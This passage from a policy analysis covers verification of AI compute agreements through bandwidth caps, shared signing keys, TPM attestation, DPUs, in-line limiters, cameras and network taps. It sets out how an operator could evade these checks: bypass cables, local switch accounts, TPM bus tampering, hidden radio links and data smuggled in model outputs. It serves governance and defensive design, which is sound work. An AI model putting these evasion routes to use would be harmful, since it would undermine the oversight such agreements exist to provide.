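Two of the proposals also cap the speed of a cluster, at 10^19 or 10^20 operations per second. Such a cap sets a minimum breakout time, since a run of 10^27 operations would take at least 116 days at 10^20 and more than three years at 10^19. A configuration limit can't support such a cap, because the cluster's potential speed includes every chip that the prover could reconnect.

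### How often a verifier must check

Suppose the verifier wants to catch a breakout before the prover has done more than a fraction p of the run. If N is the number of racks, each of which would need about 40,000 days to do the run alone, the longest tolerable gap in days is

p × 40,000 ÷ N.

The gap between checks is inversely proportional to the number of racks, so a prover with ten times as many racks needs checking ten times as often. At a tolerance of 10%, the gap is about nine days for 440 racks, 22 hours for 4,400 and less than ten hours for 10,000. If better methods halve the computing needed for a dangerous model, all these gaps halve too.

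N should include every rack the prover could use together, even in different buildings, because once the uplinks are open, low-communication methods could join several sites over long-distance links. Splitting the same chips among more facilities therefore doesn't let the verifier check each one less often.

The gap has to cover the time between checks plus the time the verifier needs to investigate an alert and someone needs to act on it, because the prover continues to train meanwhile. According to Xona Partners, Rogers needed about 14 hours to find the cause of its outage, because staff couldn't read the error logs from the crashed routers and had made several other changes the same night. Rogers owned the equipment and wanted to find the cause, so a verifier dealing with an uncooperative prover should expect to take longer.

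If the response takes 14 hours, a verifier that tolerates 10% of the run has to check a 4,400-rack cluster about every eight hours. For 10,000 racks, no schedule is frequent enough, because the prover would complete more than 10% of the run during the response alone. Continuous monitoring removes the wait for the next check but doesn't shorten the response time. For the largest clusters, the verifier therefore has to decide in advance how it will respond to an alarm, or make the limits slower to lift.

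### Detection and prevention

Configuration limits prevent large training runs as long as the prover leaves the settings alone. They also prevent accidental violations and stop a customer or rogue employee who has access only to the servers, provided the limits are set on switches that these people can't administer. If the prover decides to cheat, the limits can only help with detection, because the prover has to change something before it can start a large training run, and the change may leave a trace.

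Koopmanschap and Barten list bandwidth restrictions among "hardware-level controls", which they describe as capping what a chip can do. Five of their eight proposals include bandwidth restrictions. A restriction built into the chip fits this description, but a configuration limit holds only until an administrator changes it.

They expect that a strict regime could keep monitored facilities from breaking the rules through on-site inspectors, cameras, measurements of power and network traffic, and repeated runs of declared work. Where these leave doubt, the operator would power off the chips, and inspectors would continuously verify that they stay off. As a last resort, the operator could shut down the whole facility, which they consider reliable because the operator can cut power to every chip from a single point.

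This works best when a government is policing a company on its own territory, since officials can enter the building and cut the power themselves. When one state is checking another, the party that controls the power may be the one breaking the agreement. Koopmanschap and Barten say they did not model how states would verify each other's enforcement or respond to a detected violation. These are the main questions for a configuration limit, because detection prevents a run only if someone can stop it before it finishes.

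Their conclusion that a falling ceiling doesn't fundamentally weaken control over known facilities also applies poorly to configuration limits, because it depends on monitoring each chip individually. Under a configuration limit, a lower ceiling both shortens the breakout time and brings the prohibited run closer to what one pod can do alone.

### Leaving the agreement openly

A state can also openly stop complying. False reports then play no part, and other states have the breakout time as their warning. The frequency of checks hardly matters, because the withdrawal itself alerts them.

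Scher and Thiergart count this flexibility as a weakness. Their example is the US withdrawal, after a change in domestic priorities, from the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action, the 2015 agreement that limited Iran's nuclear programme in return for relief from sanctions. But the same flexibility would let the parties lift the limits without replacing their chips if it became safe to train large models, and a government may be more willing to join an agreement it can easily leave.

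They also point out that other verification methods would face major difficulties against years of open defiance. Controls built into AI chips, for example, would not stop a state from eventually making its own chips without them. That is a fair defence over decades, but the methods differ greatly over shorter periods, because a state would need years to design and manufacture new chips but could change settings and start training the same day.

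Easy reversal can make cheating less attractive when both sides have limits and similar numbers of chips. If one state openly leaves and starts a nine-day run, the other can lift its limits within hours and finish its own run a few hours after the first. The first state knows in advance that it would gain little by moving first. Permanent limits would take this deterrent away from the side that still complied.

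The argument weakens if one side has many more chips. A state with 4,400 racks would finish in nine days, and a rival with 440 would need three months however quickly it reacted. The argument also weakens if the first state cheats before it withdraws. With 4,400 racks on each side, a state that trained unnoticed for five days would already have done more than half the run, and its lead would be those five days plus the time the other side took to respond. The value of that lead depends on what the finished model can do, and on whether the other side would rather join the race or try to stop it.

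Reversible limits also make it easier for operators to repair their networks. Facebook found that the measures protecting its equipment from intruders slowed its recovery from an outage in 2021, though it still judged the extra security worthwhile. Limits that an operator couldn't lift would cause similar delays whenever a fault required it to reroute traffic. For a trial lasting months, or an agreement between parties that mostly trust each other, avoiding those delays may be a good reason to accept settings that one side can undo. For restrictions that have to last decades, Scher and Thiergart conclude that the parties would need something more permanent than networking equipment.

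## Taking the settings out of the operator's sole control

An operator with root access can lift a configuration limit in minutes, and may be able to hide the change, because it controls both the settings and the evidence about them. Several remedies would take away part of that control. The mildest remedies change who must approve a command to a switch, and the most drastic remove the fast connection altogether. Most come from other fields, such as cloud security, and few have been tried on an AI cluster whose owner wanted to cheat.

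### Two signatures for every change

Under shared control, each party holds a cryptographic signing key, and a change to a limit takes effect only if both sign it. Whether this stops the prover's administrators from rewriting the limits on their own depends on which machine checks the signatures.

The easiest place to require the verifier's approval is the management tool that sends settings to the switches. Many operators already make a second engineer approve each change there, so adding the verifier as an approver might take only weeks. But an administrator with root access can skip the tool by logging in to a switch and changing its settings directly.

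The login server is a better place to control the settings, because it can both record administrators' commands and refuse them before the switch carries them out. The verifier could run this server. However, engineers usually keep a local account on every switch for when the server is unreachable, and the prover can unplug a cable to cut off the server and then log in with that account.

Shared control is strong only if the switch itself checks both signatures and accepts commands no other way. Ordinary switches accept commands from anyone who logs in with enough privileges, so the manufacturer would have to build the check into signed firmware. It would also have to remove the local account, the password-recovery procedure that many vendors provide for someone with physical access to the device, and the option of installing another operating system. These changes could easily take a vendor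 a year or more, and few customers want them.

Requiring two signatures for every change would slow repairs. One compromise is to require the verifier's signature only for changes that loosen a limit. The operator could then restore a switch to its signed baseline, or tighten a cap, at any hour without waiting for the verifier. Software can check whether a change loosens a limit by running the path analysis on the old and new settings. If the new settings open no path and raise no rate, the operator's signature is enough.

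A neutral third party could hold another key, and any two of the three keys would be enough to approve a change. A verifier that doesn't answer, or that wants to damage a rival's business, then couldn't block a repair indefinitely. However, the prover and the third party could lift the limits together.

The verifier can also hold the logs. If each entry includes a fingerprint of the one before, a deleted entry breaks the chain. The prover can still falsify an entry as the device writes it.

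### Proving what a switch is running

Many newer switches contain a trusted platform module (TPM), a small security chip with its own signing key. With it, a switch can perform a measured boot, which records the software it loads when it starts:

1. The first code to run, which the manufacturer has fixed in the device, computes a fingerprint of the next piece of software and sends it to the TPM before starting it.
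2. Each piece does the same for the one after it, up to the operating system.
3. The TPM combines each new fingerprint with the value already in its register: new value = hash(old value, new fingerprint). Software can add to the register but can't set it to a value of its choice, and only a restart clears it.
4. The verifier sends the switch a random number. The TPM signs that number together with its registers, so the prover can't reuse an old answer.
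5. The verifier compares the registers with the values that the approved software should produce.

The Internet Engineering Task Force has published standards for this kind of attestation. RFC 9334 (2023) defines the roles: a device produces evidence, a checker compares it with reference values, and whoever relies on the result decides what to do. RFC 9683 (2024) applies the scheme to routers, switches and firewalls that contain TPMs. Each device carries a certificate with its serial number, which an inspector can match to the box in the rack. This makes it harder for the prover to pass the check with the TPM of a compliant switch in a storeroom.

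Attestation of this kind proves which software the switch loaded, but it doesn't cover settings, and a configuration limit is a setting. If an administrator raises the shaper on a pod's uplink from 1 Gb/s to 400 Gb/s, the switch is still running the approved operating system, so the TPM's registers stay the same and the next signed answer doesn't show the change.

There are several ways to extend the proof to the settings:

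- The switch can include its saved configuration file in the measured boot. This covers the settings at start-up but not changes made an hour later.
- The operating system can report its running settings and sign the report with a key that the TPM releases only to approved software. On a switch that runs Linux, however, someone with root access could replace the reporting program after start-up without changing the boot record. The operating system would have to deny root access to everyone, or keep measuring each program as it starts.
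- The manufacturer can build the limit into the operating system and leave out the command for raising it. Proving the software then also proves the setting. Raising the cap takes different software and a restart, and both show up in the TPM's next answer.

Hardware attestation reduces the prover's control over the evidence, but it doesn't stop anyone from raising a cap. Sarbakysh and Moskvin suggest it as a stronger alternative to taking the prover's word, and they want it to show that the traffic figures are untampered and cover every link between servers. A TPM helps show that the figures are untampered, but it can't rule out a cable that bypasses the switch.

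The verifier must still trust the makers of the TPM and the switch, and hardware like this has failed before. In 2017 researchers found that Infineon, a large maker of TPMs, had generated some keys with a faulty method, which let an attacker with enough computing power derive the private key from the public one. In 2019 Red Balloon Security showed that an attacker with root access could defeat the protected component that many Cisco devices used to check their software at start-up. The Cisco flaw is especially relevant because a prover already has root access.

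The prover also owns the building, so it can open a switch. It may then be able to reach the wires between the switch's processor and a separate TPM, clear the TPM's registers without restarting the processor, and feed in the fingerprints of approved software. Researchers have demonstrated this kind of attack on ordinary computers. Scher and Thiergart raise a similar concern about chips that would prove their own location, since anyone who extracted a chip's private key could imitate the chip.

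Between rival states, the supply chain is probably the hardest problem. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) cites a survey of methods for checking chip manufacturing that found no single technique gives enough assurance against a highly capable adversary. A saboteur could alter the material of a few transistors or swap the silicon inside a package, and nobody can patch such a flaw after installation. Attestation therefore suits a regulator and a domestic company that accept the same vendors better than it suits two governments that don't.

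### DPUs closed to the server's administrator

A DPU can enforce a limit outside the server's operating system. NVIDIA's *RDG for DPF Zero Trust (DPF-ZT) with HBN Service v26_4* (2026), a deployment guide, describes a mode in which the server's administrator sees an ordinary network card and cannot access the DPU's controls. The operator manages the DPU over a separate network, and the DPU acts as a barrier between the server and the data centre.

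"Zero trust" here means that the operator doesn't trust the server. The operator's platform team still has full control of the DPUs, and under the guide it sets the same root password on every DPU the system manages. This protects the limits from a customer or a rogue server engineer, but not from the prover as an organisation, which knows the password.

To remove the prover's control, the parties would have to give the verifier the DPU's password, control of the management network and the sole right to install software on the device. The verifier could then set the cap and read the counters. But operators use DPUs for much more than rate limits. NVIDIA describes its newest model, BlueField-4, as the control plane for a whole AI data centre's infrastructure. A foreign inspector with root access to such a device might be able to read or block the company's traffic.

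A DPU that does only one job would be easier to hand over. AMD's product brief for its Salina DPU describes a mode in which the card sits in the network path, draws only power from the server, needs no software on it and is managed over the network. AMD markets this mode to ordinary customers, so a verifier could probably buy the hardware today, but the parties would still have to agree on who owns the card and who holds its passwords.

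Amodo's 2026 prototype of a tray-level limiter suggests that the limiting itself works, and Sarbakysh and Moskvin treat its success as evidence that interconnect limits are viable. The prototype doesn't settle who should have root access.

Even if the verifier controls the DPU, traffic on the tray's other network cards may bypass it, and a technician can move a cable from the DPU to one of those cards. Inspectors would have to check the cables as well as the password.

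### A limiter in the cable

A separate box on a pod's only uplink is easier to put under outside control than a DPU, because it has one function and sits outside the server. Lucid Computing proposes two such boxes in series, one from each side, so that the prover could not raise the cap alone and would not be the only source of evidence. Each party would have to trust only its own box. Lucid also wants the parties to develop the load balancer together, from commodity hardware or open standards.

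A box made by a rival government and installed in a data centre creates an espionage risk. Encryption removes much of that risk, because a limiter needs only the size of each packet. Sarbakysh and Moskvin note that the prover could encrypt everything that passes through. The box could still leak other information, such as when the service is busy, over the link it uses to report to the verifier.

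In their design for a more complicated device, Cankaya and colleagues put a passive optical splitter on the reporting fibre. The splitter divides the light into two copies without any processor, so the prover receives an exact copy of every bit that the verifier receives. Both sides can inspect a splitter far more easily than a chip, and the same solution would work for a limiter.

If the parties preferred one jointly built box per pod, they could dismantle a random sample to look for tampering. A violator would have to tamper with many boxes, because one unrestricted pod can't train efficiently with pods whose boxes still work. Suppose a cluster has 4,400 racks and the violator needs 440 of them free of limits, enough to finish Lucid's reference run in about 91 days. If inspectors dismantle 44 random boxes, they have about a 99% chance of finding at least one that was tampered with. But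 this assumes they can recognise the tampering, and a flaw hidden inside a chip might go unnoticed. Using two boxes per pod, from different supply chains, avoids that problem.

The hardware is ordinary, but nobody has yet shown that the whole arrangement withstands attack. Lucid Computing plans to build a proof of concept and have testers attack it on a partner's cluster. The simplest attack is to run a cable around the limiter, so somebody still needs to monitor the wiring even if the prover can't reconfigure the limiter.

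### Slower optics, missing cables and a visible switch

Physical changes undercut the premise of the root-access argument, because editing a setting can no longer make the equipment carry more traffic. Cankaya adds in *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* that a wire's location is firmer evidence than the addresses in the packets it carries.

Replacing fast optical modules with slow ones has the same weakness as slowing ports, because the combined bandwidth of a rack's many slow links still far exceeds the cap. Slow optics make sense mainly when a pod has a single external port that accepts a 1 Gb/s module.

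Removing cables looks like a much bigger obstacle. At two minutes per cable, a team of 50 would need about 21 hours to reconnect all the back-end cables of a 440-rack cluster.

A violator wouldn't need all the cables, though. One 400 Gb/s cable per rack is ample for a low-communication run, and ten people could connect those in about an hour and a half. Three per rack could carry the average traffic of Scher and Thiergart's ordinary Llama run. The violator might not need the switches either, since technicians could connect each rack directly to the next in a ring. Removing cables therefore delays a low-communication run by hours rather than days, unless the prover also has to buy new equipment.

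The larger benefit is that people have to do the work by hand, possibly in front of a camera. The camera should belong to the verifier and sign its images, because the prover controls the building, the power and the lights. The agreement can treat a camera that goes dark as a breach, like telemetry that stops. Locked covers over unused ports would also help. Scher and Thiergart describe a more ambitious way to protect a monitoring processor beside each AI chip, using an enclosure that destroys the chip if it detects tampering. They think one version could be designed, tested and ready to retrofit in under two years.

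Scher and Thiergart prefer a limiter with a visible switch. An operator can restore full speed in seconds, for example to load a model, but someone has to walk to the device to do it, and a camera records the switch's new position. The verifier must be sure that the visible position matches what the circuit is doing. A mechanical switch that moves the fibre from a slow port to a fast one would be easier to check than a lever that sends a signal to a chip.

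They expect this to require physical access and monitoring, but only minor changes to existing technology and no access to the prover's code. More generally, they argue that access to the building can often substitute for verification technology that isn't ready. That is true here, but the host country then has to admit foreign inspectors and leave their cameras running.

### Where a limit stops being a configuration limit

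A cap is still a configuration limit if the prover's own management tool requires approval for changes, because an administrator can bypass the tool. Adding attestation also leaves it a configuration limit, because attestation makes changes easier to detect but doesn't prevent them.

The limit stops being a configuration limit when the prover can no longer change the value alone. Under shared control, this happens when the switch itself requires signatures from both sides and allows no other means of access. It also happens when the verifier takes sole control of a DPU or an in-line box. The cap is still a number in memory, and the verifier could raise it with one command if both sides agreed to end the restriction.

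This also means the limit can turn back into a configuration limit without anyone noticing. If the prover learns the DPU's password or finds a flaw in the signature check, it can again change the setting at will. A missing cable can't fail in this way because it has no password or signature check. The operator can still change the visible switch alone and quickly, so the switch's value depends entirely on whether someone sees the change and responds.

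### Taps that record the traffic

Limits restrict how much data crosses a boundary but can't show what the data is. Network taps deal with this by copying the traffic or taking fingerprints of it, so that the verifier can check the content later. Cankaya and colleagues propose the following arrangement for the links between an AI data centre and the outside world:

1. A device on each link computes fingerprints of everything that passes. Only the fingerprints go to the verifier, and the prover keeps the original data.
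2. The device also rewrites parts of each packet that could hide a message, such as unused header fields, and sends packets on a fixed schedule so that their timing can't carry one.
3. Later, the verifier picks fingerprints at random, and the prover has to supply matching data to a secure facility.
4. The facility repeats the declared work and checks that it gives the same outputs.

If the prover misreports one record in a thousand, 3,200 random checks have about a 96% chance of finding at least one false record, however much traffic there is.

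Recomputation can also limit the data hidden in a link's traffic to far less than any practical bandwidth cap would allow. A model's outputs vary slightly between runs, which leaves room to hide about 0.1 bits in each token. Cankaya and colleagues calculate that a cluster of 200,000 GPUs, each producing 2,000 tokens per second, could smuggle out about 40 Mb/s. That is about 14 kb/s for a rack of 72 GPUs, or roughly 1/70,000 of Lucid's cap. If taps covered every pod's uplink, that rate would be far too low for any published training method. But the design doesn't limit hidden data coming in, and at 40 Mb/s a violator could still send a one-terabyte model out of the building in under three days.

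Taps can also support claims that a configuration limit can't. For example, *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* lists checking that a cluster runs only approved models.

A tap at the edge of the building doesn't capture traffic between pods, so on its own it targets only the export of a hidden training run's results and doesn't prevent the run itself. Cankaya and colleagues acknowledge this and plan further work on taps inside the cluster. Cankaya estimates that these would cost about 0.2% to 1.5% of the facility's total cost up front, compared with under 0.01% for edge taps. On a $10 billion data centre, that is $20 million to $150 million instead of less than $1 million. Links inside racks also often use copper, which a passive splitter can't copy, and Cankaya expects at least a year of preparation before anyone could manufacture taps for them.

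Taps with recomputation also demand much more of the prover than a limiter does. The prover has to keep its customers' requests and the model's answers for as long as the agreement requires, and make its software repeatable enough for another machine to reproduce the results. The facility that repeats the work needs the model's weights, so both sides have to trust that nothing leaks from it. Lucid Computing accepts that taps with recomputation, if they work, give stronger guarantees than its own design, but argues that these demands make them slower to deploy. It presents traffic shaping as a first phase on the way to them.

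Amodo Design's *Network Traffic Hashing* sets out the options for what to fingerprint, from whole packets to reassembled messages. Operators don't normally keep packet headers, so nobody could reproduce a whole packet's fingerprint later unless the prover stored the headers too.

Progress so far is modest. Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months. Their simulation ran at about 39 Mb/s, compared with 100 Gb/s for a typical link at the edge of a data centre, though other researchers have built packet-rewriting devices that run at 100 Gb/s. *Fides*, an open-source test project, reports that Amodo sorted the engineering work for taps and recomputation into 17 tasks and rated only four as active. The account is second-hand and its categories add up to 18, so it is only a rough guide.

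### Links that nobody declared

Every remedy that acts on a known cable fails if the data can take another path. A hidden fibre is the greatest danger because it can be as fast as the official network. Radio is slower, but an ordinary Wi-Fi card could carry the 105 Mb/s that each pod must send in Scher and Thiergart's low-communication run, so a few pods could train together this way. With 440 racks in one hall, the uploads alone would total about 46 Gb/s, which is probably more than Wi-Fi could carry there. An inspector with a radio receiver would also notice the signals. Narrow radio or laser beams between racks would be harder to detect.

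Opening the GPU machines to look for wireless parts, as Lucid Computing plans, would reveal most of these at the time of the inspection, but a replacement server could later bring in a new radio. Lucid therefore adds random inspections and countermeasures against wireless signals, but leaves the full physical security plan for later work.

Slower channels matter less for limits than for taps. Cankaya and colleagues mention signals sent through power lines or heat, and consider it futile to try to stop every bit from escaping. Such channels are far too slow for training updates of several gigabytes, but they could still carry a short, valuable answer out of a data centre, which is a problem for a tap that is supposed to account for everything.

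Staff could also carry storage drives between racks. At the pace of Meta's Llama run, a violator would have to swap drives in every rack at least every couple of hours to synchronise often enough, and a camera should catch that.

### Comparing the remedies

Equipment is a small part of the burden for most of these remedies. A 1 Gb/s limiter is cheap compared with a rack of GPUs, and unplugging a cable costs almost nothing. The larger burdens are inspectors, slower repairs and pods that can only answer requests, and operators bear them for as long as the agreement lasts.

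The times in the table are rough estimates for a cluster of several hundred racks whose owner has already agreed to the remedy. "Time to reverse" means how long the prover would need, without the verifier's help, to restore enough bandwidth for training.

| Remedy | What the verifier must still trust | Time to deploy | Time to reverse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two approvals in the prover's own tool | The prover's administrators | Weeks | Minutes |
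| Two signatures checked by the switch | The switch maker, and that no cable bypasses the switch | A year or more | Hours, by replacing or bypassing switches |
| Attestation of software and settings | The makers of the TPM and switch, and the secrecy of the TPM's key | Weeks for software, longer for settings | Minutes, but the next report should show it |
| DPU under the verifier's control | The DPU maker, and that all traffic passes through the DPU | Months | Hours, by moving cables |
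| Two in-line limiters, one from each side | Its own box, and that no cable bypasses it | Months | Hours, by cabling around the boxes |
| Removed cables, watched by cameras | The cameras, and that there are no hidden links | Days to weeks | Hours, in view of the cameras |
| Visible hardware switch, watched by cameras | The cameras, and that the switch position is accurate | Under two years | Seconds per pod, in view of the cameras |
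| Taps with recomputation | Its own taps, the secure facility, and that there are no hidden links | Months for a demonstration, probably years at scale | Not applicable, because taps record traffic without capping it |
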